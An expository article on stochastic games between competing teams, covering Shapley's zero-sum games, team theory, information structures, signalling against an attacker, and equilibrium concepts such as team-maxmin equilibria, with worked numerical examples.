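# Stochastic games between competing teams and their equilibria

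## What is a stochastic game between two teams?

A stochastic game between two teams is a mathematical model of a contest that unfolds over time. Members of a team share one objective, the two teams compete, and the situation changes depending on everyone's actions and chance. For example, two companies might each run a fleet of automated cars in the same city. Every few seconds, each car picks a direction, which affects both what its fleet earns now and where the cars, passengers and traffic will be a minute later. The cars in a fleet share a goal, but each sees only its own street, and messages between them may arrive late. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) gives rival fleets of this kind as one example and the DARPA Spectrum Challenge as another. In that American defence research contest, teams of radio transceivers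 competed to send as much data as possible through their own networks.

The model combines two ideas from the 1950s. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined the stochastic game for two individual opponents, and the economist Jacob Marschak proposed the team as a simple kind of organisation.

### Shapley's game for two players

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who act on a changing system. The *state* $x$ describes the current situation and includes everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) presents the standard form, which has finitely many states and actions. At each stage, both players see the state $x$, then player 1 chooses an action $a$ and player 2 simultaneously chooses an action $b$. Player 1 pays player 2 an amount $c(x,a,b)$, which may be negative. Both players then learn each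 other's action, and the next state is $x'$ with probability $q(x' \mid x,a,b)$, where $q$ is called the *transition rule*. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's loss is the other's gain.

The players care about the whole stream of payments, so the model needs a way to combine them. With a *finite horizon*, play stops after a known number of stages and the payments are summed or averaged. With *discounting*, play goes on forever, but a payment $t$ stages from now counts only $\delta^t$ times as much as one today, for some discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In Shapley's own game, every stage carried some chance of ending the game, and there was no discount factor, according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game*. If the game continues after each stage with probability $\delta$, expected future payments shrink exactly as they would under discounting.

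A small example from Renault, with names added for the actions, shows how being predictable can hurt a player. At each stage, each player either waits or moves. If both wait, player 1 pays nothing and they face the same choice at the next stage. If both move, player 1 pays nothing at that stage or any later one. If exactly one of them moves, player 1 pays 1 at that stage and at every later stage. So player 1 wants the two choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If player 1 always waits, player 2 moves and collects 1 at every stage from then on. If player 2 always waits, player 1 waits too and never pays.

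A *mixed action* is a probability distribution over actions. A player who draws an action from it prevents the opponent from knowing in advance which action to respond to. Without an opponent, this reason to randomise disappears. The game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing system, and Renault shows that in the discounted case this decision-maker can do as well as possible without randomising.

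Shapley proved that every such game has a *value* $v(x)$ for each starting state: player 1 can hold the expected discounted payment down to $v(x)$, and player 2 can push it up to $v(x)$. The values satisfy

$$v(x) = \operatorname{val}\Big[(1-\delta)\,c(x,a,b) + \delta \sum_{x'} q(x' \mid x,a,b)\,v(x')\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is a table with one row for each action of player 1 and one column for each action of player 2. Each entry adds today's payment to the expected value of the next state. The factor $1-\delta$ only keeps the total on the same scale as a single payment. The symbol val stands for the value of this one-shot game when both players may use mixed actions. This value exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

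The equation has exactly one solution, even though $v$ appears on both sides. Suppose two guesses for $v$ differ by $D$ in the state where they are furthest apart. When each is put into the right-hand side, the entries of the two tables differ by at most $\delta D$, because averaging over next states cannot enlarge a gap and the factor $\delta$ shrinks it. The value of a one-shot game changes by no more than the largest change in any of its entries, so the two results also differ by at most $\delta D$. If both guesses were solutions, the results would equal the guesses, which is possible only if $D = 0$. *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) gives the usual form of the argument, in which the right-hand side is a contraction and Banach's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees a unique solution.

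The same argument gives a way to compute the solution by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In the waiting game with $\delta = 0.75$, the recursion reduces to $v = 1/(2 - 0.75v)$. Starting from 0, the successive guesses are 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661, and they converge to $2/3$. Each player's best plan is to wait with probability $2/3$ at every stage while the choice remains open. For a general discount factor, the value is $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\delta})$. It rises from one half towards 1 as the players become more patient, because player 2 then loses almost nothing from a stage in which both wait.

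The plan ignores how long the players have been waiting. Shapley's theorem also establishes that both players in a discounted game have optimal strategies that are *stationary*, meaning that the mixed action depends only on the current state. With a finite horizon, the optimal mixed action also depends on the number of stages left, and one computes the values backwards from the last stage.

Neither property holds if the players care about the long run without knowing how long it is. In a game called the Big Match, one player predicts at each stage whether the other will play left or right, and earns 1 for a correct prediction. Play continues after a prediction of "right", but after a prediction of "left" that stage's result is repeated at every later stage. The value is one half for every finite horizon and every discount factor. Yet, as Renault explains, the predictor has no strategy based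 only on the state and the stage number that secures any positive amount over all sufficiently long horizons. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that the predictor can secure an amount as close to one half as desired by remembering the opponent's record and risking "left" less often when past predictions have gone well. Research on competing teams has mostly been limited to finite horizons and discounting, which are already difficult.

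### What makes a group a team

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific account of organisations and began with teams, which he considered a particularly simple case. Roy Radner, who developed the theory with him, defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Team members have no reason to mislead each other or hold back effort, so the only difficulty is acting well together when each knows something different. Radner (2018) places the subject between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games.

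Early team theory mostly studied static teams, in which what one member knows does not depend on what another has done. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) studied dynamic teams, in which it does depend on this. For example, a car that blocks a junction changes what a second car sees. How the second car should interpret what it sees depends on the rule the first car was following, but the team has to find that rule as part of the same solution. Ho and Chu blamed this dependence for the lack of progress on dynamic teams up to then.

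They also separated two standards that coincide for a single decision-maker. A plan is *member-by-member optimal* if no member can improve it alone. The other standard, which a team wants to meet, is that no joint plan does better. Suppose two cars earn 2 by meeting in the north, 1 by meeting in the south and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting in the south is member-by-member optimal, because a car that goes north alone earns nothing, but the best joint plan is to meet in the north.

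Team membership is fixed throughout the game, so cars never change fleets, and the only question is how each fleet should drive. Cooperative game theory, as Tang and colleagues point out, instead studies how players with different objectives form groups.

### The model with two teams

Replace Shapley's two players with two teams, and let each member have its own view of the system. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, give a general version. Team $i$, for $i = 1, 2$, has $N_i$ members. At time $t$ the state is $x_t$, and every member chooses an action. Write $a_t$ for the list of actions that the members of Team 1 choose and $b_t$ for Team 2's list. The state then changes according to

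$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, a_t, b_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. This is another way to write a transition rule: the function $f_t$ and the distribution of the noise together fix the probability of each next state.

Members need not see $x_t$. Each receives an observation, which may depend on the state, on everyone's previous actions and on noise of its own. Let $I_t^{i,j}$ stand for everything that member $j$ of team $i$ knows at time $t$. The member's strategy $g^{i,j}$ is a rule that turns this knowledge into an action, or into a distribution over actions. The members' strategies together form the team's strategy $g^i$, and a pair of team strategies produces the expected total cost

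$$J(g^1, g^2) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_1(x_1, a_1, b_1) + c_2(x_2, a_2, b_2) + \dots + c_T(x_T, a_T, b_T)\big].$$

Team 1 tries to minimize $J$ and Team 2 tries to maximize it. The horizon $T$ is finite, but a large $T$ can approximate an infinite-horizon discounted game because the omitted later stages contribute little to $J$. Games between teams need not be zero-sum. Tang and colleagues allow any finite number of teams, each with its own reward. This setting fits a price war in which both companies can lose money.

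This model extends Shapley's only through the objects $I_t^{i,j}$. The *information structure* specifies who knows which observations and past actions at each time. In the simplest one, everyone sees the state and all past actions, as in Shapley's game. Even then, teammates choose simultaneously, so a car knows where its teammates are but not which way they are about to turn.

In a second information structure, teammates share what they see after a delay of $d$ steps. In the version Tang and colleagues study, each car knows its own position immediately and its teammates' positions $d$ steps late, and every car in both fleets sees all past actions. With a delay of three, a car at time 10 knows its own positions up to time 10 and its teammates' positions up to time 7. It must estimate their later positions from their actions and any noisy public signals.

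Old reports are *common information*, which every player in the game has, only if the rivals receive them too. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, both teams see the observations after the delay, so only recent observations remain *private information*. In the version of Tang and colleagues, the reports stay inside the fleet, so a position from time 7 is then known to all the teammates but still private with respect to the game as a whole.

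### Three ways for a team to choose its actions

Under a *pure strategy*, members do not randomise, so each always takes the same action given the same knowledge. Because the team agrees on its strategy in advance, a member who later learns what a teammate knew can work out what the teammate did. Ho and Chu remark that this deduction fails once members use mixed strategies, because the teammate's knowledge no longer determines the action.

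Under *independent randomisation*, each team member has a private source of chance. Suppose two cars of one fleet must each go north or south, the first going north with probability $p$ and the second with probability $r$. They both go north with probability $pr$ and both go south with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$. If each tosses a fair coin, they end up apart half the time. They can be sure of staying together only if neither randomises, and then the rivals can predict where they will go.

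*Joint randomisation* removes the dilemma. The cars share one coin that the rivals cannot see, and both go north on heads and south on tails. They always stay together, and the rivals can do no better than guess. Formally, joint randomisation allows any distribution over the team's combined pure strategies, not only the products of members' separate distributions that independent randomisation allows. The cars need not communicate during play, because the company can load the same secret list of random numbers into every car beforehand. This assumes that the team can keep the list secret, which depends on the application. Kartik and colleagues mostly assume independent randomisation, and note that a shared hidden source of randomness can help teammates coordinate.

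A single player can also randomise either by drawing a complete pure strategy before play begins or by drawing a fresh action at each decision. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods are equivalent for a player with *perfect recall*, one who never forgets what it has known or done. For any strategy of either kind, some strategy of the other kind produces the same probabilities over the whole course of play, whatever the opponents do.

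Each car may well have perfect recall, but a fleet treated as one player usually does not. When the second car chooses, it may not know what the first car saw or which way it turned, so the fleet has in effect forgotten its own earlier move. Kuhn's theorem therefore applies to each car but not to the fleet. For example, the fleet can draw between the complete strategies "both north" and "both south" with equal chances, but the two cars cannot reproduce this plan with separate draws.

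## What changes when a cooperating team faces an opponent?

A single team with no opponent can do as well as possible in a finite problem without randomising. Suppose a company whose fleet has no competitor in its city tosses a fair coin to choose between two joint plans with expected costs of 4 and 6. The toss gives an expected cost of 5, while always following the first plan gives 4. Randomising, whether independently or jointly, only averages over the expected costs of pure strategies, and an average is never lower than its lowest term. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives this result for the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of one team whose members see different things. Finding the best pure strategy can still be extremely hard.

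Without an opponent, extra information never hurts the team either, because a member who receives a new observation can ignore it. Members can also convey private information through actions that others observe, which is called *signalling*. For example, a car might turn north exactly when its own street is jammed, so that a second car can infer the jam from the turn. The detour may delay the first car, but the information it reveals doesn't hurt the team.

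All of this stays true against an opponent whose strategy never changes, because the team can treat the opponent as part of the environment and include its behaviour in the transition rule and the costs. The problem is then cooperative, but its solution may fit only that opponent. Suppose a fleet earns 1 if neither of its two cars meets a rival, and the rival goes north 60 per cent of the time. The best reply is to send both cars south every time, which earns 0.6 on average. A rival who notices this will go south too, and the fleet will earn nothing. If the fleet instead used a secret coin flip to pick one direction for both cars, it would earn 0.5 on average whatever the rival did.

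### Signalling while the attacker watches

An opponent who adapts also makes signalling risky, since it may read the same signals as the teammates. Kartik and colleagues built a small game around this risk. An attacker threatens two sites, left and right, and at any time exactly one of them is vulnerable. One member of Team 1, the signaller, knows which. The other member, the defender, does not know and must choose one site to protect. The attacker does not know either, and can strike both sites at once in a blanket attack or target one of them. Team 1 pays the following costs:

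| | Blanket attack | Targeted attack on the vulnerable site | Targeted attack on the other site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender at the vulnerable site | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Defender at the other site | 20 | 15 | 0 |

If a targeted attack hits the vulnerable site, the attacker stays active and the vulnerable site is redrawn at random, with equal odds. If it misses, the attacker becomes passive and can do no damage until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.3 at each stage. The vulnerable site is also redrawn when the attacker recovers. A blanket attack makes the attacker passive with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The game lasts 15 stages with a discount factor of 0.9.

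The signaller has two actions. They affect neither the costs nor the sites, and are useful only as signals, which everyone has seen by the next stage. The defender and the attacker have the same information, so they assign the same probability $p$ to the left site being vulnerable, starting at 0.5.

With these costs and probabilities, if the attacker launched only blanket attacks, the signaller should reveal the vulnerable site at every stage, and the expected total cost would be about 57. An attacker who adapts to that policy waits for the signal and then hits the vulnerable site, which raises the cost to about 84. A signaller who never reveals anything keeps the cost to about 71, so the best policy against the fixed attacker does worse than silence against one who adapts.

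Kartik and colleagues used a dynamic program over beliefs to find a policy between these extremes, and estimated that Team 1 can hold the cost to about 65.2 against any attacker. Their search for the best signalling rule can get stuck at a local optimum, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

The *value function* of this program gives the expected total cost for each starting belief. It has a concave peak at $p = 0.5$, falls on either side to minima at about 0.28 and 0.72, and rises again as the belief approaches certainty. A single stage of the game already has this shape. When $p \ge 0.5$, the defender protects the left site. A blanket attack then has an expected cost of $10p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 10p$, and a targeted attack on the left site has an expected cost of $15p$. The attacker chooses the attack with the higher expected cost. The cost is 15 at $p = 0.5$,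 falls to 12 at $p = 0.8$, where the two attacks have equal expected costs, and climbs back to 15 at $p = 1$.

The signaller can now send one signal before this single stage. The cost stays at 15 if it says nothing or reveals the vulnerable site. But it can instead take its first action with probability 0.8 when the left site is vulnerable and 0.2 when the right site is. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the left site is vulnerable then becomes 0.8 after the first action and 0.2 after the second. The expected cost is 12 in both cases, because the defender learns something useful while the attacker doesn't learn quite enough to prefer a targeted attack.

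In the full game the attacker switches to targeted attacks at a belief of 0.72 rather than 0.8, partly because a hit keeps it active and sends the defender back to an even guess. The computed signalling rule follows the same logic as in the single stage. At a belief of 0.5, the signaller's action probabilities differ sharply between the two sites, so its actions reveal a lot. At 0.72 the probabilities are nearly identical and its actions reveal almost nothing, because even a slight hint could trigger a targeted attack. Above 0.72 the attacker targets the left site immediately. The signal then makes no difference, because the attack will either lead to a new random choice of site or leave the attacker passive.

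At intermediate beliefs, how much the team should signal depends on which site is vulnerable. Suppose the belief is 0.6, so that the defender protects the left site. If the right site is the vulnerable one, the team wants to move the defender quickly. If the left site is vulnerable, the defender is already in the right place, and a clear signal would mostly help the attacker. The computed rule uses different action probabilities in the two cases so that the team signals more in the first.

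Secret randomness shared by the signaller and the defender would ease the conflict, although Kartik and colleagues do not allow it here. The signaller could scramble each signal so that only the defender could decode it. The attacker would still learn some of the secret by seeing which site the defender then protects.

### Information that makes its owner worse off

Private information can also leave its owner worse off, even though the owner is free to ignore it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a card game from Bassan and colleagues. Player 1 guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses agree, each player gets \$2. If they differ, the player who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing. When neither player has seen the card, player 2 does best by naming the colour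 player 1 didn't, and each wins \$3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets \$2.

The result is the same if only player 1 sees the card. Player 1 would like to ignore it and keep the old \$3, but player 2 has no reason to believe that player 1 is ignoring it. If player 2 kept naming the other colour, player 1 could name the true colour and collect \$6 every time. Knowing this, player 2 copies player 1's guess, which leaves each with \$2.

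Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*, give an example with two teams of $N$ members each. Chance draws a number $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and every member picks a number in the same range. Only the team averages matter. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for these averages, Team 1 pays

$$c_1 = \begin{cases} 2(x-m_1)^2 + (m_1-m_2)^2 & \text{if } m_2 \neq x,\\ (x-m_1)^2 + 2 & \text{if } m_2 = x,\end{cases}$$

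and Team 2's cost is the same with the roles swapped. Each team wants to be close to $x$ and to the other team, but pays a large penalty if the other team hits $x$ exactly.

If nobody knows anything about $x$, an exact hit has probability zero and only the first line matters. Team 1's best reply to $m_2$ is $m_1 = (1+m_2)/3$. Team 2's best reply has the same form, so the only solution has both averages equal to $1/2$. The second term then vanishes, and each team's expected loss is twice the variance of $x$, which is $2 \times 1/12 = 1/6$.

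Now suppose every member sees $x$. As long as Team 2 misses $x$, Team 1's best reply is $m_1 = (2x+m_2)/3$, which is a third as far from $x$ as Team 2 is. Team 2 replies to Team 1 in the same way, so the only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both teams to choose $x$. There the second line applies and each team's cost is 2. Neither team can avoid the penalty by moving, because it applies whenever the other team chooses $x$. Both teams would prefer to ignore $x$ and stay at one half, but then either could cut its own expected cost from 1/6 to 1/18 by moving towards $x$.

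The rise from 1/6 to 2 depends on the jump in cost at an exact hit. If both teams stopped at the same point a small distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$, each team's cost would be only $2\varepsilon^2$, and moving could reduce it by at most $4\varepsilon^2/3$. Teams that ignored such small reductions would be better off with the information than without it. The card game has no such jump, so it is the more robust example of harmful information.

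A team that can commit in advance may gain by promising not to use everything it learns. Falco (2026), in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, studies teams whose members cannot talk but can all watch an opponent react to them. The members can learn something from the reaction that none of them knows alone. For instance, each member might know the result of one coin toss, while all of them need to know whether the total number of heads is odd. An opponent who knows the answer and acts on it reveals it to all of them at once.

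The opponent in this model wants to hurt the team but also has a task of its own, so the game is not zero-sum. In one version, $N$ members each try to match an unknown quantity $\varphi$. Each has a noisy private estimate, and the opponent knows $\varphi$ exactly. The members put weight $c$ on the value that the opponent's action suggests and weight $1-c$ on their own estimates. If the opponent distorts the suggested value by $\delta$, the team's expected loss grows by $Nc^2\delta^2$. This is worth $\psi N c^2 \delta^2$ to the opponent, where $\psi$ is the weight it puts on harming the team. The distortion also costs the opponent $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa k^2\delta^2$ on its own task, where $\kappa$ is the weight of that task and $k$ measures how strongly its ideal action depends on $\varphi$. Lying therefore does not pay if

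$$c^2 < \frac{\kappa k^2}{2\psi N}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1/4 and the team commits to a weight just below one half, the opponent reacts honestly. If team members were free to change their minds, they would then want to rely completely on that reaction, and an opponent who anticipated this would lie. The gain depends on the opponent knowing the team's rule and believing that the team will keep to it.

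### Why extra information is safe in a zero-sum game

In 1953, David Blackwell, who also helped to solve the Big Match, worked out when one source of information is better than another for a single decision-maker. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone who sees only the second could imitate the first by adding noise. For finite problems, he proved that one source is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Many pairs of sources have no such ranking, because each is better for some problems.

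For teams, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel replace this with *correlated garbling*. Member $i$'s poorer observation $\tilde y^i$ comes from that member's own richer observation $y^i$ and some noise $Z$:

$$\tilde y^i = h^i(y^i, Z).$$

A correlated garbling replaces each team member's observation with a signal that depends only on that observation and on noise. The noise is independent of the state and of all the observations, but teammates may share it. For example, a shared coin toss is a correlated garbling of no information. It tells the members nothing about the state, so a team without an opponent gains nothing from it. Under technical conditions, one information structure is at least as good as another in every cooperative team problem exactly when the second is a correlated garbling of the first. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya had earlier proved a version for two-member teams in finite problems.

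In a zero-sum game between teams, better information cannot hurt the team that gets it, provided the other team's information stays the same. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this for teams that can randomise jointly, which ensures that an equilibrium exists under their conditions. Suppose Team 1, which minimises the cost $J$, gets better information. Let $(g^1, g^2)$ be the teams' equilibrium strategies before the change and $(h^1, h^2)$ their equilibrium strategies after it. Then

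$$J(g^1,g^2) \;\ge\; J(g^1,h^2) \;\ge\; J(h^1,h^2).$$

The left-hand side is the old equilibrium cost and the right-hand side is the new one. The second inequality holds because Team 1 could ignore its new information and play $g^1$, so its best reply to $h^2$ does at least as well. This argument alone doesn't settle how the two equilibrium costs compare, because it compares two strategies of Team 1 against the same opponents, and the opponents have also changed their strategy from $g^2$ to $h^2$.

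The first inequality deals with that change. Team 2 could already have played $h^2$, but it chose $g^2$ because no other reply to $g^1$ does more damage. Switching to $h^2$ therefore cannot hurt Team 1 if Team 1 keeps playing $g^1$. This step fails in the card game. When player 2 switches from contradicting player 1 to copying, player 1's expected payoff falls from \$3 to \$2 even if player 1 ignores the card. Player 2 did not copy earlier because copying would have cost player 2 money too. In a zero-sum game, anything that hurts one side helps the other, so the opponent would already be using its most harmful reply.

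The guarantee covers only information that the opponents do not also receive. One information structure is better for Team 1 than another in every zero-sum game only if it gives Team 1 better information, Team 2 worse information, or both. If both teams learn more, the effect depends on the game. The attack-and-defence example is such a case, because a public signal informs both the attacker and the defender.

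A player can do better with a less accurate report if it is less correlated with the opponent's. In an example from Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, player 1 tries to guess which of four equally likely numbers chance has drawn. A correct guess earns 12, but only 5 if player 2 guesses the same number, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 earns. If both see the same report, which is right 90 per cent of the time, both follow it and player 1 expects 4.5. If they instead see separate reports with independent errors, right 85 per cent of the time for player 1 and 90 per cent for player 2, player 1 expects 4.845, because player 2 now sometimes misses when player 1 is right. This change makes the errors independent, whereas a garbling of player 1's information would only add noise to the shared report. If player 1 sees a garbled version that is right 85 per cent of the time, while player 2 still sees the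 original, player 1's expected payoff falls from 4.5 to 4.263.

### When every member responds best but the team does not

So far each team has chosen its whole strategy jointly. Ho and Chu's weaker standard, under which no member can improve the plan alone, is usually called *person-by-person optimality*. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) equates it with a Nash equilibrium among the teammates. Every jointly optimal strategy has this property, as *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) points out, but so do many poor strategies.

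For some static teams the two standards coincide. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits Radner with the basic results on when this happens. In the simplest case, the cost is smooth and convex in the members' actions. If no member can lower the cost alone, its slope is zero in each member's direction and therefore in every direction. A convex function is at its minimum wherever its slope is zero, so the members cannot lower the cost by acting together either.

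If a team's loss is convex but not smooth, its members may be unable to improve alone even when they could improve together. Suppose two cars choose positions $a$ and $b$ on a line and share the loss $|a-b| + 0.1\,|a+b|$. The first term penalizes separation, and the second, with a smaller weight, penalizes the distance of their midpoint from zero. At $a = b = 1$ the loss is 0.2. If one car moves toward zero alone, the first term rises ten times as much as the second falls, so neither car moves. If both moved to zero, the loss would be 0.

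Signalling can trap a team in the same way. In the attack-and-defence game, suppose the signaller acts at random, the defender ignores the signals, and the attacker always launches blanket attacks. The signaller gains nothing by becoming informative while the defender ignores the signals, and the defender gains nothing by using them while they are noise. The attacker has no better option, since a targeted attack would be right only half the time. No player gains by changing strategy alone, and the cost stays at about 71. If the signaller and the defender changed together while the attacker carried on as before, they could reduce it to about 57.

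## What counts as an equilibrium between teams?

An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody has a reason to abandon. In a game between teams, "nobody" could mean no single player or no team. The outcome also depends on how teammates may randomise.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player gains by deviating alone. In a *team Nash equilibrium*, no team gains even if several of its members deviate together. The attack-and-defence game has a Nash equilibrium in which the signaller sends only noise and the defender ignores it. This is not a team Nash equilibrium, because the two could gain by changing their strategies together.

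Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan (2023), in *Mean-field games among teams*, argue that an equilibrium between teams has to allow for such joint changes, because teammates can make agreements before the game. In symbols, the strategies $g_*$ form a team Nash equilibrium if

$$J^i(g_*^i, g_*^{-i}) \;\le\; J^i(g^i, g_*^{-i})$$

for every team $i$ and every strategy $g^i$ that the team could use instead. Here $J^i$ is the expected cost of team $i$, and $g_*^{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the other teams. Since $g^i$ specifies what every member does, the condition covers changes by any number of members. The condition for a Nash equilibrium covers only changes by one member at a time. When teammates randomise independently, every team Nash equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not team Nash equilibria.

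Two further concepts are based on the best outcome a team can guarantee against any opponent. The *team-maxmin equilibrium* (TME) applies when the team's members randomise independently, and the *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation* (TMECor) applies when they randomise jointly.

### A game of matching and evading

Two teammates face one opponent. In each period, all three choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if its members match each other and differ from the opponent. Otherwise it scores nothing and sits out the next period. Everyone sees all past choices, and the discount factor is 0.9. The team wants to maximise its expected discounted total score, and the opponent wants to minimise it.

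Suppose the team succeeds with probability $p$ whenever it is active, and let $V$ be its expected total from the start of an active period. A success earns one point and leaves the team active in the next period. After a failure, the team is next active two periods later, when everything counts $0.9^2 = 0.81$ times as much. So

$$V = p\,(1 + 0.9V) + (1-p)\,0.81V, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{p}{1 - 0.9p - 0.81(1-p)}.$$

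The total rises with $p$, so in every active period the team wants $p$ as high as possible and the opponent wants it as low as possible.

If all three players always choose 0, the team never scores because the teammates match the opponent. No player can gain by switching to 1 alone, since a teammate who did so would no longer match the other, and an opponent who did so would let the team score. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, worth 0 to the team. It is not a team Nash equilibrium, because if both teammates switched to 1, they would score in every period and collect a total of 10.

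With joint randomisation, the teammates can toss a hidden shared coin and both play the number it selects. They always match, and they differ from the opponent half the time whatever the opponent does, so $p = 1/2$ and the total is $0.5/0.145 \approx 3.45$. The team cannot guarantee more than this, because no team strategy achieves $p > 1/2$ against an opponent who also tosses a fair coin. These strategies form the TMECor. They are also a team Nash equilibrium, because neither side can improve its result, even if both teammates deviate together. The two concepts coincide in every finite zero-sum game in which teams can randomise jointly, because each team then acts as a single player randomising over combined pure strategies, and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies.

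Now suppose the teammates must randomise independently. One chooses 1 with probability $x$ and the other with probability $y$. They succeed with probability $xy$ if the opponent chooses 0, and with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$ if the opponent chooses 1. An opponent who knows $x$ and $y$ will make the choice that gives the lower probability. The smaller of two numbers is never above the square root of their product, so

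$$\min\{xy,\ (1-x)(1-y)\} \;\le\; \sqrt{x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)} \;\le\; \tfrac14.$$

The last step holds because $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$ are each at most $1/4$. The teammates reach this bound if each flips a separate fair coin, so the best they can guarantee is $p = 1/4$, for a total of $0.25/0.1675 \approx 1.49$. This is the TME. They cannot do better by using past play as a shared signal, because the opponent has seen it too.

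Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works through a one-period version of this game in which the team wins if all three players' pennies match. Relabelling the opponent's choices turns one game into the other.

### The TME as the best Nash equilibrium

If the opponent also tosses a fair coin, the TME is a Nash equilibrium because no player can move $p$ from $1/4$ by deviating alone. It is not a team Nash equilibrium, since the teammates could raise $p$ to $1/2$ against this opponent by agreeing to always choose 0.

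No other Nash equilibrium of the game is better for the team than the TME. In any Nash equilibrium, the opponent holds the team to the lowest total possible given the team's strategy. By the definition of the TME, that total cannot exceed 1.49 for a team whose members randomise independently. The Nash equilibria of this game therefore give the team between 0 and 1.49.

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the TME for one-shot games between a team and a single opponent. Their main result is that for any team strategy with the best guarantee, the opponent has a reply that completes it to a Nash equilibrium, according to Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*.

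The reply exists because the team's guarantee is already the best possible. If small changes by the members could raise the payoff against every opponent action that holds the team to its guarantee, the team could guarantee more. The combined effect of several small changes is approximately the sum of their separate effects. This makes the problem linear, so a separation argument like the one behind the minimax theorem gives a mixture of the opponent's actions against which no member gains by changing alone. This argument does not rule out a gain from a large change by several members together, which is why a TME can fail to be a team Nash equilibrium.

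### Why it matters who commits first

Suppose one team must commit to a strategy first, and the other replies knowing the strategy's probabilities but not the outcomes of its random choices. The *lower value* is the payoff when the maximising team commits first, and the *upper value* is the payoff when the minimising team does.

In the match-and-evade game with independent randomisation, the lower value is 1.49, the value of the TME. To find the upper value, suppose the opponent commits to choosing 1 with probability $z$. The teammates can then both choose whichever number the opponent is less likely to choose, and they succeed with probability $\max\{z, 1-z\}$. The opponent's best choice is $z = 1/2$, so the upper value is 3.45. The team doesn't need a shared coin when it replies, because the opponent has already committed and cannot exploit a predictable choice.

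The difference between the upper and lower values is the *duality gap*, about 1.96 here. This gap rules out a team Nash equilibrium in independently randomised strategies. Suppose there were one, with total $V$. Each side would be playing a best reply to the other. Whatever the opponent plays, the team has a reply that earns at least 3.45, so $V$ would be at least 3.45. But the opponent can always hold the team to at most 1.49 by replying to its strategy, so $V$ would also be at most 1.49, a contradiction.

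If each side keeps replying to the other, play never settles. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the teammates can stop randomising and always choose 0. The opponent then does best by choosing 0, so both teammates want to switch to 1. If the teammates can randomise jointly, the upper and lower values coincide and the game has a value of 3.45.

### What a team loses without a shared coin

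*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) measures this loss by dividing the team's payoff in the TMECor by its payoff in the TME, and calls the ratio the *price of uncorrelation*. In a one-shot game with one opponent, $k$ teammates, $m$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most $m^{k-1}$.

Some games reach this bound. Suppose the team scores 1 only if all its members choose the same action as the opponent. With joint randomisation, the members can all choose the same random action, which matches the opponent's with probability $1/m$. With independent randomisation, each member has to match the opponent's action separately, and the best guarantee is $1/m^k$. With five teammates and ten actions, the team's guarantee is 10,000 times smaller without joint randomisation. With two teammates and two actions, it is half as large, as in a single period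 of match-and-evade.

The loss is never larger because a team can turn any joint plan into an independent one while losing only a limited amount. But the team's guarantee can drop sharply if each member simply keeps the frequencies it had in the joint plan. Suppose the plan sends two cars north together with probability 0.99 and south together with probability 0.01. If each car drew separately with the same probabilities, both would go south only once in 10,000 times. If south is the only direction that works against one of the opponent's actions, the guarantee could fall to a hundredth of what it was.

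Basilico and colleagues instead let one member keep its frequencies from the plan, while every other member chooses evenly among the actions it uses in the plan. Both cars then go north with probability 0.495 and both go south with probability 0.005, half as often as before. In general, each joint action keeps at least $1/m^{k-1}$ of its original probability. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that share of its guarantee.

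In Basilico and colleagues' experiments, the loss was usually much smaller. They generated three- to five-player games with random payoffs and found average ratios close to 1. In three-player games with many actions, the ratio settled at about 1.15. This may overstate the loss, because in larger games their solver could give only a lower bound on the TME. But random payoffs do not make coordination especially important. In one class of games with more structure, based on price competition between firms, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

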